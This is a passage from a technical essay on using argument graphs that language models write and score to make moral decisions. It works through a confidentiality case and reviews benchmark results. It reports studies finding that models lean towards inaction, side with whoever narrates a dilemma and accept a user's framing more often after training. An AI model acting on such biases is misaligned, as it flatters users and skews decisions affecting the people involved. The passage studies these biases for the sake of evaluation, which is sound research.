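Random noise reverses the verdict under quadratic energy about 33% of the time for $s = 0.1$ and 41% for $s = 0.2$. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 can alone put a score off by 0.05, almost twice the radius.

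Civit and colleagues describe DF-QuAD as the most reactive of the three semantics they studied and warn that this may make it less robust when preferences are noisy. They regard quadratic energy as a good compromise between responsiveness and stability. In the case, the final strength is indeed steadier under quadratic energy. An error of 0.1 in every score can raise R from 0.35 to 0.47 under DF-QuAD, but only from 0.498 to 0.515 under quadratic energy. However, R starts so close to 0.5 under quadratic energy that even a small rise changes what the assistant does.

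The third semantics in their study, the Euler-based one, leaves scores near 0 or 1 almost unchanged. It uses the same energy $d$ as quadratic energy but computes

$$\sigma(a) = 1 - \frac{1 - \tau(a)^2}{1 + \tau(a)\,e^{d(a)}},$$

where $e$ is the usual constant, about 2.718. E then lowers H only from 0.8 to 0.76. H still beats C, and the assistant tells the daughter, with no error in any score. Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random rankings and settings for the feeding robot and recorded which pace each semantics chose. With the top and bottom scores equally far from 0.5, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics agreed in 98% of cases, and each agreed with DF-QuAD in about 85%. These percentages come from a single graph with six arguments, and the case of the man and his daughter is one where the pair that nearly always agreed gives opposite verdicts.

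A related measure is the smallest total change to the initial strengths that would alter the result. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for changes to initial strengths that produce a desired ordering of final strengths, and prefer those with the smallest total. In the case under DF-QuAD, the smallest change is to lower C alone by slightly more than 0.30. An error of 0.124 in each of the three scores totals more, about 0.37, but could be harder to notice because no single score looks badly wrong.

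Like others in this literature, Kampik and colleagues also use "stability" to mean that an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its initial strength. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both have this property. The system in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* doesn't, because its formula maps the initial strengths of such arguments to final strengths between 0.50 and 0.73. A semantics can have this property and still give verdicts that a tiny error would reverse, as quadratic energy does here.

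### Averaging, intervals and an uncertain verdict

The simplest way to reduce noise is to ask for each score several times and take the average. If the errors are independent, the average of $m$ answers has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{m}$. Averaging four answers would reduce the noise from 0.2 to 0.1, and the chance of a reversal under DF-QuAD from 14% to 1.5%.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the answers share. If a model systematically undervalues autonomy and its scores for C vary around 0.35, a hundred answers will average about 0.35. That is below the weakened H at 0.40, so the assistant tells the daughter. Using several models helps only if their biases differ, but Michael and colleagues found that current models in general tend to be overconfident.

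The kind of bias also matters. If a scorer overrates all three arguments equally, the verdict only gets firmer, because C and E both gain. If it underrates all three equally, the verdict changes only when the error exceeds 0.3. But if it overrates arguments for one side and underrates those for the other, an error of just 0.124 is enough to change the verdict. A moral leaning in the scorer is therefore more dangerous here than general overconfidence, and it is also harder to detect.

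Scores can also become more consistent without becoming better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own comparisons of its arguments as the reward. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous moral scenarios 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whichever party was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), it accepted a user's framing more often, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

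A system could also accept ranges instead of exact scores. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people struggle to name an exact number and often confuse an argument's initial weight with its strength after objections. They instead ask for an interval for each argument's final strength and work backwards to initial weights that would produce it. Their method can also detect intervals that no weights could produce. For example, under DF-QuAD a person who gives E a strength of at least 0.5 cannot consistently give H a final strength above 0.5. A language model might also confuse the two quantities. If it gives H only 0.4 because of the doctor, DF-QuAD will apply the same objection again and reduce H to 0.2.

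If each base score is given as a range, we can find the range of the verdict by calculating it twice, once with the scores at the ends of their ranges that most favor R and once with them at the ends that least favor it. With an error of up to 0.1 in each score, R lies between 0.24 and 0.47 under DF-QuAD, and between 0.46 and 0.52 under quadratic energy. The second range includes 0.5, so the scores don't settle the matter.

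The "uncertain" band in inference-time argumentation has a similar purpose, but its limits are fixed in advance. With limits of 1/3 and 2/3, R at 0.35 falls just inside the band, even though fairly large errors would not change the verdict. How far support must exceed attack to reach a limit also depends on the semantics. With a neutral root, reaching 2/3 takes a margin of 0.33 under DF-QuAD and 0.71 under quadratic energy. For a decision about an action, it would be better to report "uncertain" whenever the stability radius is smaller than the scorer's typical error. The developer would still have to decide what the assistant does then. It could ask a person, but asking the daughter would inadvertently settle the question.

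### What a correct score would be

A score can be wrong only if there is a correct score to compare it with. The stock-trading expert's weight comes close to having a correct value, because it estimates how often the expert is right. It is less clear what a moral argument's score should measure.

In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken distinguishes three kinds of strength. Logical strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, either taken alone or in view of all the other arguments. Dialectical strength is how well the argument holds up in a critical discussion, and rhetorical strength is how well it persuades an audience. C shows how much the three can differ. Its premise is certain, and it gives a good but defeasible reason for silence. In a discussion, someone could reply that promises can lapse when a life is at risk.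 C may persuade the man's friends but not his daughter. Prakken doubts that the three kinds should be combined into one number, since they serve different purposes.

The semantics of a QBAF is supposed to account for the other arguments, so an argument's base score should presumably measure only how well its premises support its conclusion. ArgLLM's prompt uses the phrase "compelling case", which could also mean a persuasive one, and scorers may well respond to persuasiveness. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had models compare arguments, the small model's overall preference agreed most often with its preference on rhetoric, while a larger 31-billion-parameter model's agreed most often with its preference on logic.

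One possible standard is human judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared both models with crowd ratings on 15,000 pairs of arguments about debate topics, showing each model every pair in both orders. When a model preferred the same argument both times, it agreed with the crowd in about 80% of cases. Agreement was 93% for the small model and 95% for the larger one where the crowd's preference was strongest, but only 55% and 57% where the crowd was nearly evenly split. Conflicts like the one between H and C are probably this close, and in close conflicts a small error in a score can change the verdict. A crowd's average also shows what people find convincing, which may not be what should decide whether a man's secret is kept.

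Separating the two readings of a base score, as credence and as importance, might partly solve the problem. A developer could ask the model separately how likely each argument is to be true and how much it should count if it is. For C, the answers might be 1.0 and 0.7. For E, the first answer would be the chance that a call to the doctor gets the man back on his tablets or under supervision, which a doctor could estimate and later experience could correct. Only the second question is moral. The man, his daughter and the care provider might answer it differently without any of them being mistaken, so "error" in that part of the score can only mean a departure from the judgment of whoever has the right to decide.

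## What happens when the model leaves arguments out or favours one side

The stability radius covers only errors in the scores of arguments that the model wrote. An omitted argument has no score, but its absence affects the root exactly as a score of 0 would. Leaving out E, whose score is 0.5, is therefore equivalent to an error of 0.5. This is more than the 0.375 that the verdict can tolerate under DF-QuAD when only E's score is wrong.

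### Leaving out E

Without E, R rises from 0.35 to 0.55 under DF-QuAD, and a value-based audience that ranks health first accepts H. In both cases the assistant tells the daughter. Nothing in the output shows that an argument is missing, because the tree is well formed, the arithmetic is right, and a reader sees one sensible reason on each side.

The stability radius isn't a reliable warning sign either. Without E, the verdict changes when $0.8 - \varepsilon = 0.7 + \varepsilon$, so the radius is 0.05 under both semantics. Under DF-QuAD, this is less than half the original 0.124, which might prompt a cautious developer to look again. But under quadratic energy, the radius rises from 0.026 to 0.05, so the graph looks about twice as stable without its decisive argument.

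### Writing H twice

A model can also favour a side by repeating itself. Suppose E is back in the graph, but the model has added a second supporter of R, "If the daughter knew, she could keep him safe", with a score of 0.6. This is a paraphrase of H, but nothing attacks it. The supporting side now has strength

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - 0.60) = 0.76,$$

which beats C at 0.70. R rises to 0.53, and the assistant tells the daughter.

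The paraphrase makes the program count the same point twice, and E's objection doesn't apply to the second version. If the program also drew an attack from E to the paraphrase, DF-QuAD would reduce the paraphrase's strength to 0.30 and R's to 0.44. Under quadratic energy, the double counting is enough to decide the case even when E attacks both versions.

| Graph | R under DF-QuAD | R under quadratic energy | Accepted set, health ranked first |
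|---|---|---|---|
| As stipulated | 0.35, keep quiet | 0.498, keep quiet | {C, E}, keep quiet |
| E missing | 0.55, tell | 0.505, tell | {H}, tell |
| Paraphrase of H added | 0.53, tell | 0.61, tell | {E, paraphrase}, tell |
| Paraphrase added, E attacks it too | 0.44, keep quiet | 0.57, tell | {C, E}, keep quiet |

The last column assumes that the paraphrase and C attack each other, as H and C do. Value-based frameworks don't count arguments. Ten copies of H are therefore no stronger than one if E attacks them all, but a single copy that E doesn't attack is enough to change the verdict.

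### One argument for each side

ArgLLM limits repetition by requesting exactly one supporter and one attacker, but this can make a lopsided question look balanced, because only the scores can then show that one side has a much weaker case. Suppose the proposal is to tell the man's neighbours. A fluent model will find some argument for it, perhaps that they could look in on him, and might score this 0.6. Against it, the model might write that telling them betrays his confidence for little benefit, and score this 0.8. R is then 0.40. The assistant keeps quiet, but 0.40 is closer to 0.5 than the 0.35 for telling the daughter, so telling the neighbours looks like the more open question. If the weak argument were scored 0.1 instead, R would be 0.15.

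The quota can also cancel a good objection. The table of possible answers in the section on writing arguments had a supporter and an attacker for each of H and C. If all four score 0.5, each pair cancels out, so H stays at 0.8, C stays at 0.7, and R is 0.55. The graph now includes E, but the assistant still tells the daughter, because the program also requested a supporter for H. The model wrote that she could watch for warning signs, and this argument cancels E even though it mostly spells out what H already claims.

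MArgE has no such quota, so the model's leaning can also affect how many arguments each side gets. Three supporters that each score only 0.4 have a combined strength of 0.78 under DF-QuAD, which is enough to beat C.

### How many moral considerations models raise

The closest measurements of omission come from benchmarks that count the considerations in a model's answer. For one of these, *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 people with training in moral philosophy write at least 20 scoring criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas. About 39% of the 23,018 criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies a particular consideration. The researchers then had a language model judge the thinking traces of 14 reasoning models, meaning the text these models produce before their answer, or a summary of that text.

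On average, the traces met 52.7% of the criteria about identifying considerations. The figures ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for a large Qwen3 model. In a dilemma about using AI for mental-health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients.

People don't mention everything either, so these figures are less bad than they look. As a check, experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets meant to be of high quality averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the benchmark's overall score, where a perfect analysis gets 1.

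Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the task hid much of what the models could do. They asked models to list criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three frontier models captured 83.6–89.0% of the human criteria, weighted by importance, whereas their open-ended analyses had scored 68.2–71.9%. Four small models improved more, from 53.5–58.4% to 81.2–86.2%. A developer should therefore get more considerations by requesting a list than an analysis, and probably many more than by requesting a single attacking argument.

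Models still left out some considerations that people raised. Zhu and Lazar took 100 dilemmas in which human-only considerations seemed most common and compared the human lists with those of 11 models. They counted 2,542 considerations that appeared only in the human list, or about 2.3 per comparison, and 5,748 that appeared only in the model's. Many of the model-only items are advice about how to reason, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, and couldn't serve as arguments for or against an action. Excluding the two categories that contain most of this advice leaves 1,715 human-only and 2,360 model-only considerations. This correction is rough, because those categories probably also include practical suggestions like E. Models added practical steps more often than people did (594 against 132), while people more often added general duties and rights (101 against 31).

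Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite 44% of the human criteria to make them more general, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. They take this as evidence that the original criteria were too narrow. But a graph may need the narrower criteria. A suggestion to consider less intrusive options could satisfy a general criterion but would be a weak attack on H unless it mentioned the doctor.

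#### The same arguments from every model

A model's list of arguments can look complete but omit arguments other people would make. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays by five models from different companies. They extracted each essay's main argument and had a model judge which arguments substantially overlapped. When the models received only the debate question, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. In longer essays from Boston Review, the figures were 18.4% and 78.6%.

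One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers did. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences in hygiene, or the futility of trying to control a messy life.

Even when essays shared a main argument, 41.0% of the supporting points in people's essays were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' essays. People tended to give specific cases and concrete solutions, while the models used more abstract concepts and hedged generalities. The difference matters because the verdict in the case depends on a concrete alternative.

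If a model does write an unusual argument, a scorer may rate it lower. Kim and colleagues had six automatic evaluators compare essays that used common arguments with essays that used unusual ones, and all six favoured the common ones, in 59% to 75% of debates. An argument can therefore be in the graph and still have little effect because it is unusual.

Studies of values have more mixed results. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments of 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons given for them. On a list of 60 values, the models' ten most frequent made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the human ones. A model with this tendency would be very likely to write C, and might write it several times in different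 words.

By contrast, the generated debates that Li and colleagues studied appealed to slightly more of Schwartz's ten values than human debates did. The two results are compatible because a long debate can easily cover ten broad values, while a short justification measured against 60 narrower values shows which ones a model favours. Still, the three most prominent values in a generated debate matched those in the human debate on the same topic only 57% to 67% of the time.

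### Which side models lean towards

Omissions do less harm if they affect both sides equally. The best-documented bias in moral answers is towards doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *OMIT the Action* with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. The first version asks whether the driver will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so their only consistent preference is for inaction.

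Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, averaging 30%. Larger models in the same family did so less often. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so in 6% to 25%. The benchmark raised these rates by keeping only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different ethical theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. In a random sample from the same pool, the first eight models averaged about 17%.

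Language models apparently prefer inaction more strongly than people do. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, four models and 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas, and the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, although GPT-4o did not, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases and the version without that training had neither, so the training probably caused them.

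In the case of the man and his daughter, staying silent means not acting. A model that is biased towards inaction might write more attacks on R or give C a higher score, and the resulting decision would look like respect for the man's autonomy.

A developer can test for this with paired questions. Suppose the assistant is about to send the daughter a message automatically, and the proposed action is to stop it. C now supports the root, H attacks it and E still attacks H. With the same scores, DF-QuAD gives the new root $0.5 + (0.70 - 0.40)/2 = 0.65$, which is 1 minus the original 0.35. Quadratic energy has the same symmetry when the root is neutral. If the developer runs the whole pipeline on both versions and the two results don't add up to 1, the generator or the scorer must have treated them differently. Some of that difference may be justified, since many people think causing harm is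 worse than allowing it.

Other leanings are harder to predict. In debates with two clear sides, the models that Kim and colleagues tested supported the proposition in 56.1% of essays and opposed it in 34.5%, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% for people. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of four dilemmas in which the people involved differed in protected attributes. All nine showed significant biases, but their preferences depended on the model and the dilemma. Including the man's age or ethnicity in the prompt could therefore affect which arguments the model writes and how it scores them.

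A developer should be careful about correcting for a bias measured with differently worded questions. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up.

### Remedies for missing arguments

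#### Changing the request

When a model is asked to argue against itself to correct one-sidedness, the order of the steps matters. In *OMIT the Action*, the average rate at which models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma rose from 30% to 40% when they gave a tentative answer, wrote the strongest case for the opposite and then answered again. Reasoning step by step before answering lowered the rate to 14%, and stating a general principle first lowered it to 21%. Part of this improvement was illusory, because these two methods also raised the share of dilemmas in which models chose to *act* in both versions, from 6% to 14% and 11% respectively.

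One explanation is that a model defends an answer it has already given. Lee and colleagues likewise found that when models failed to reason well about the CLASH dilemmas, they had often committed to an answer early. This is a reason to collect arguments for both sides before any model gives a verdict, as ArgLLM does with a neutral root.

Critical questions are more specific, and the one about alternatives could well produce E. But a fixed list leads only to the kinds of objection that its author anticipated. None of the four questions in ArgMed-Agents covers whether the assistant has promised anything or who has a right to know.

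A related approach is to list the options before writing any arguments. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that an artificial moral assistant should give its user all the considerations needed for an informed decision. In their framework, the model first derives the relevant actions from a description of the situation, then works out their likely consequences, and then judges the actions against moral values. "Tell his doctor" would probably appear as an option in the first step. The risk is then that the model leaves an action off the list, but the list is shorter than the arguments and easier for a person to check.

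#### Adding models and standpoints

Several different models together find more arguments than one does, but the gain is limited. When Kim and colleagues requested deliberately diverse essays, a typical model recovered between 50% and 55% of the distinct human main arguments. If five such models missed arguments independently, together they would recover about 97%. They actually recovered 73.9%, so they must tend to miss the same ones. Together, the five models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. A group of models is therefore better at finding standard objections than at finding an unusual one that is specific to this family's circumstances.

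Asking the model to write from each affected party's standpoint might help more in this case. The man's doctor would have an obvious reason to propose E, so a model writing as the doctor might propose it. Nobody can consult the daughter without revealing the secret, so asking the model to write from her standpoint is the nearest substitute.

The evidence on such prompts is modest, however. Kim and colleagues gave models a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography and had them write from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote as different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, still less than half the human figure. Russo and colleagues found that adding age and gender to the prompt brought models no closer to human judgments than the best plain prompts did. Using sets of values that people had applied to similar topics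 worked better, improving agreement with human judgments by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. This method needs a large record of human reasons, and it can only reproduce the values of the people who wrote them.

The developer must also identify the affected parties, because a model that leaves out patients in a dilemma about mental-health care won't suggest writing from a patient's standpoint.

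#### Searching human debates and merging duplicates

Retrieval from human debates can supply arguments that models rarely write, but the resulting selection may not be closer to what humans would choose. Li and colleagues compared R-Debater, a retrieval-based debating system, with general-purpose models. Its three most prominent values matched the human ones 63% of the time, which is within the range of the general-purpose models. Searches also favour material that resembles the query, so a search about telling relatives would find many discussions of confidentiality, but perhaps none that suggests telling a doctor instead.

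Merging duplicates can reduce repetition, but it can't add an argument the model left out. MArgE's merging step compares arguments from different models' trees, so it would miss a paraphrase of H written by the same model that wrote H. Similarity scores can also miss many duplicates. Zhu and Lazar used a similarity threshold of 0.70 to identify similar criteria, then had GPT-5.4 read possible matches in context. About a third of the 5,181 pairs that GPT-5.4 accepted as matching or close scored below 0.70, so a program that merged by that threshold would have kept both versions of many similar points.

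The opposite mistake, merging an objection with the argument it attacks, is worse and could delete E. A safer rule is to merge only arguments with the same target and on the same side, and to transfer every attack on either version to the merged argument.

#### Asking a person

A person can contribute facts that no model or document contains, for example that the man's doctor is also his daughter's friend. It is probably better to ask people what matters before showing them the graph, because once they see a tidy set of arguments they may check only those. But people also seem to leave out a lot, including people with training in moral philosophy, since 5,748 considerations appeared only in models' lists. It is probably best for the person and the models to make separate lists and then combine them. The result will still reflect who took part. If the care provider's staff write the human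 list, it may well contain more about liability than about what it is like to have one's children told.

### Why nobody can prove that a graph is complete

Suppose that in one situation E doesn't exist, because the man has no doctor, and the model correctly writes only H and C. In another, he has a doctor, but the model leaves E out. The two graphs are identical, so no test that examines only the graph can distinguish a complete graph from an incomplete one. Dung's framework doesn't prevent an omission from changing the result, since one new unattacked argument can remove any argument it attacks from the grounded extension, however well the old graph defended it.

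A test that also examined the facts would need a list of all relevant arguments, and no such list exists for ordinary moral questions. New arguments can come from facts nobody has mentioned, options nobody has considered, or new objections to familiar arguments. A developer can stop when further requests produce nothing new, but this doesn't show that the arguments are complete, because other models or prompts might produce more.

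A developer could try to estimate the total number of arguments from the overlap between two models' lists, as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. If two models each list ten arguments and eight are the same, the estimated total is $10 \times 10 / 8 = 12.5$. The method assumes that the models find arguments independently. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is false, because all the models find the common arguments easily. The estimate will therefore usually be too low.

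A developer can calculate how strong a missing argument would have to be to change the verdict. The table gives the required strength for the original graph under DF-QuAD, where R is 0.35, with one unattacked argument added at a time.

| Where the missing argument would go | Score needed to reverse the verdict |
|---|---|
| supporting H | above 0.375 |
| attacking C | above 0.43 |
| supporting R | above 0.50 |
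| attacking E | above 0.75 |

The calculation shows where to look first for such an argument, but not whether one exists. The section on writing arguments already includes candidates for the first two rows among its possible answers. If the model added just one argument, either that the daughter could watch for warning signs or that a promise of silence can lapse when a life is at risk, and scored it 0.5, the assistant would tell her. So there is no more reason to think the graph is complete with E than without it.

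## Whether the formal step improves the decisions

A graph may lead to good decisions most of the time even if nobody can prove it is complete. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers by comparing a pipeline's accuracy with that of a model asked directly. The formal step has raised accuracy by a few points in some tests and lowered it by ten or more in others. Much of the accuracy comes from the model's own judgment of the claim.

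### Factual claims

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims. Half the claims in each set were true. They used language models to turn questions and answers from existing tests into claims, then corrected the claims by hand. The claims from TruthfulQA concern common misconceptions, those from StrategyQA need several steps of reasoning, and those from MedQA come from medical board exams. Seven models judged all three sets, but GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, judged only the medical claims.

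The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy and a simple average over all 22 combinations of model and claim set.

| Method | GPT-4o, medical claims | Average of 22 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 67% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 85% | 69% |
| Stated confidence in the claim | 82% | 66% |
| ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 1 | 74% | 61% |
| ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 2 | 76% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, scored root, depth 1 | 83% | 67% |
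| ArgLLM, scored root, depth 2 | 80% | 66% |

GPT-4o reached 85% with a direct question, 74% with a neutral root at depth 1, and 83% when it also scored the claim. Sampling error with 500 claims is about three or four points either way, so the difference between 83% and 85% could be due to chance, but 74% is clearly worse.

A model that states its confidence in a claim, without any arguments, is right 66% of the time on average. Adding two arguments and a semantics to the same kind of opinion raises the average to 67%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two figures are identical on all three claim sets. Either the arguments rarely changed the verdict, or they introduced about as many errors as they corrected. With a neutral root, the verdict depends only on the arguments and their scores, and the average falls to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. A neutral root beat all three ways of asking without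 arguments in only one of the 22 combinations.

These models are old now. Newer ones probably write and score arguments better, but they also answer direct questions better, so the comparison could go either way.

MArgE tests the same point more cleanly, because it adds a stronger model in two separate places. Ng and colleagues had three small models write arguments about claims from the same three sources. The stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scored only the arguments in one version and both the arguments and the claim in the other.

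| System | TruthfulQA claims | StrategyQA claims | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, neutral root, depth 1 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, scored root, depth 2 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

When GPT-4o mini scored only the arguments, accuracy stayed fairly close to that of the small models. When it also scored the claim, accuracy rose by an average of 13.3 points across the configurations tested. Compared with GPT-4o mini's opinion of the claim alone, adding the arguments raised accuracy by 3.5 points and 1.0 point on two of the three sets but lowered it on medical claims. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models' arguments caused the drop, since those models know less about medicine.

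MArgE compares well with a free debate. Ng and colleagues tested a debate in which two small models argued for three rounds and GPT-4o mini chose the winner, with one debater always assigned to the correct answer. The result depended heavily on the roles. On TruthfulQA claims, a debate between Llama and Phi reached 84.2% when Phi opened and Llama defended the truth, but only 59.4% when Phi opened and defended it. MArgE reached about 82% with the same two models. A developer would already have to know the correct answer to choose the better debate arrangement, but not to use MArgE.

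#### Claims with retrieved evidence

ArgRAG had the most impressive early results. A language model first labels each retrieved passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program discards the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which remaining passages support or contradict each other. Every passage and the claim start with a strength of 0.5, and the quadratic energy semantics determines the verdict.

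Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on public health claims and on claims by US presidential candidates, for which the evidence came from Reddit discussions. With GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages per claim, accuracy on the health claims was 83.8% without any documents, 67.0% when the model read the documents itself, and 89.8% with ArgRAG. On the political claims, the figures were 72.5%, 71.6% and 80.4%. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, the gain over using no documents was smaller, at 1.5 percentage points on the health claims. The formal semantics does not account for all of the gain, because ArgRAG also filters out irrelevant passages and asks the model directly if none are relevant.

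Han and colleagues got the opposite result with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran ArgRAG on three other collections of claims, with either five or ten passages per claim, and in all six settings it did worse than the model reading the same passages directly. On the AVeriTeC fact-checking claims with ten passages, ArgRAG scored 62.3%, compared with 78.0% for the model reading the passages and 68.0% for the model without them. One likely reason is that direct reading had produced poor results in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which left ArgRAG more room for improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled conflicting passages much better.

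Han and colleagues also designed a method for retrieved evidence, Qlt-Arg, which uses Dung's grounded extension. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. The model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and which ones the semantics accepted, and makes the final decision. In its best general configuration, Qlt-Arg beat ordinary reading in all six settings, but by only 0.2 to 3.1 points.

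The semantics often excluded no passages. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. On one collection, the list of accepted passages helped the model only when it was given with their credibility scores. The list alone lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%, while the list and scores together raised it to 80.3%.

### Debates with a known outcome

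The same study includes the largest test on disputes between people. Han and colleagues collected 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six kinds of debate. The questions ask whether a reply changed a forum poster's mind, which side won an online debate or a Chinese debating contest, which side gained more support from a live audience, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with a disputed page. The researchers removed any text that revealed the outcome.

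Their method for these questions, Qnt-Arg, differs from ArgLLM in three ways:

- For each speaker in the debate, a model writes an argument about the outcome from that speaker's point of view, and says whether it supports or attacks the root. At depth 2, it adds one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker.
- It scores each argument and each arrow separately, so a sound argument with little bearing on its target has less effect.
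- The root's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 1 | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked directly | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, neutral root | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, root scored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.3% |
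| Qnt-Arg, root scored by Perplexity Decider | 78.4% |

ArgLLM scored almost nine points lower than the model that wrote its arguments. On the Wikipedia discussions, the model was right 97.4% of the time when asked directly, while ArgLLM was right 87.4% of the time. Giving the root claim a neutral starting score discards the model's opinion, even when that opinion is almost always correct.

At depth 2, ArgLLM scored 64.6%. Basing the arguments on the actual speakers, with a neutral root and ArgLLM's way of scoring, raised this to 72.4%. Scoring the arrows separately raised it to 74.8%, and adding Perplexity Decider's opinion of the outcome produced Qnt-Arg, which scored 78.4%. The largest improvement, 7.7 points, came from better arguments rather than the formula, since every version used DF-QuAD.

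The fairest way to isolate the formal step is to compare systems in which one model does everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was correct 74.4% of the time when asked directly and 75.3% when it wrote the arguments, scored them and scored the root, a gain of about 20 correct answers out of 2,186. Perplexity Decider was correct 76.5% of the time when it did all the scoring, slightly below its 77.0% without arguments. The best configuration combines two models with different strengths and beats the better of them by 1.4 points, or 31 answers.

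About 22 of those 31 came from the Supreme Court cases, where Qnt-Arg scored 81.0% against Perplexity Decider's 76.6%. But a majority vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than both, at 83.6%. Qnt-Arg showed no gain over Perplexity Decider on the live-audience debates or the Wikipedia discussions.

#### When the formula overrules a confident model

Qnt-Arg helped most when Perplexity Decider's initial confidence was low. When that confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported loss of 0.63 points implies that this group contained about 1,270 questions. The remaining 900 or so must therefore have had a net gain of 39 correct answers, or a little over four points.

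This makes sense, because only a very one-sided graph can overturn a high root score. When a model writes such a graph against a confident and usually correct opinion, the error is often in the graph. A developer could use the semantics only for uncertain cases, but would need a way to tell whether the model's confidence was reliable.

#### Computing the verdict or reading the graph

One of the clearest results in favour of the formal step is the earlier finding that the formula scored 78.4%, compared with 75.1% for a model reading the same graph.

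The difference may partly reflect how much each method relied on the starting opinion. That opinion, from Perplexity Decider, was the most accurate single input, and the formula always gives it a fixed weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could discount it, and scored close to the 74.4% it achieved without any graph. If the starting opinion were poor, following the inputs this closely could be a disadvantage.

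### What carries over to ethical decisions

No published experiment seems to have run a complete pipeline, with arguments written by a model and judged by a formal semantics, on moral dilemmas. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) comes closest in form, because the roots of its graphs are options for a decision rather than factual claims. Training and testing usually favour factual claims. For example, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* removed opinions from its test set partly by searching for the word "should", which would also have removed "The assistant should tell the daughter".

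Some debates in Han and colleagues' collection concern moral questions, but the answer key records which side gained more audience support. In a debate on the motion that people should accept performance-enhancing drugs in competitive sports, the side in favour gained 19 percentage points and the side against lost 4, so the correct answer was that the side in favour won. Perplexity Decider gave this outcome a score of 0.385. Qnt-Arg raised it to 0.526, largely because of two rebuttals casting doubt on whether emotional anecdotes would win over undecided listeners. Without them, the score would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong. The arguments are about persuasion, and success at this task is little evidence of whether athletes should be allowed to take the drugs.

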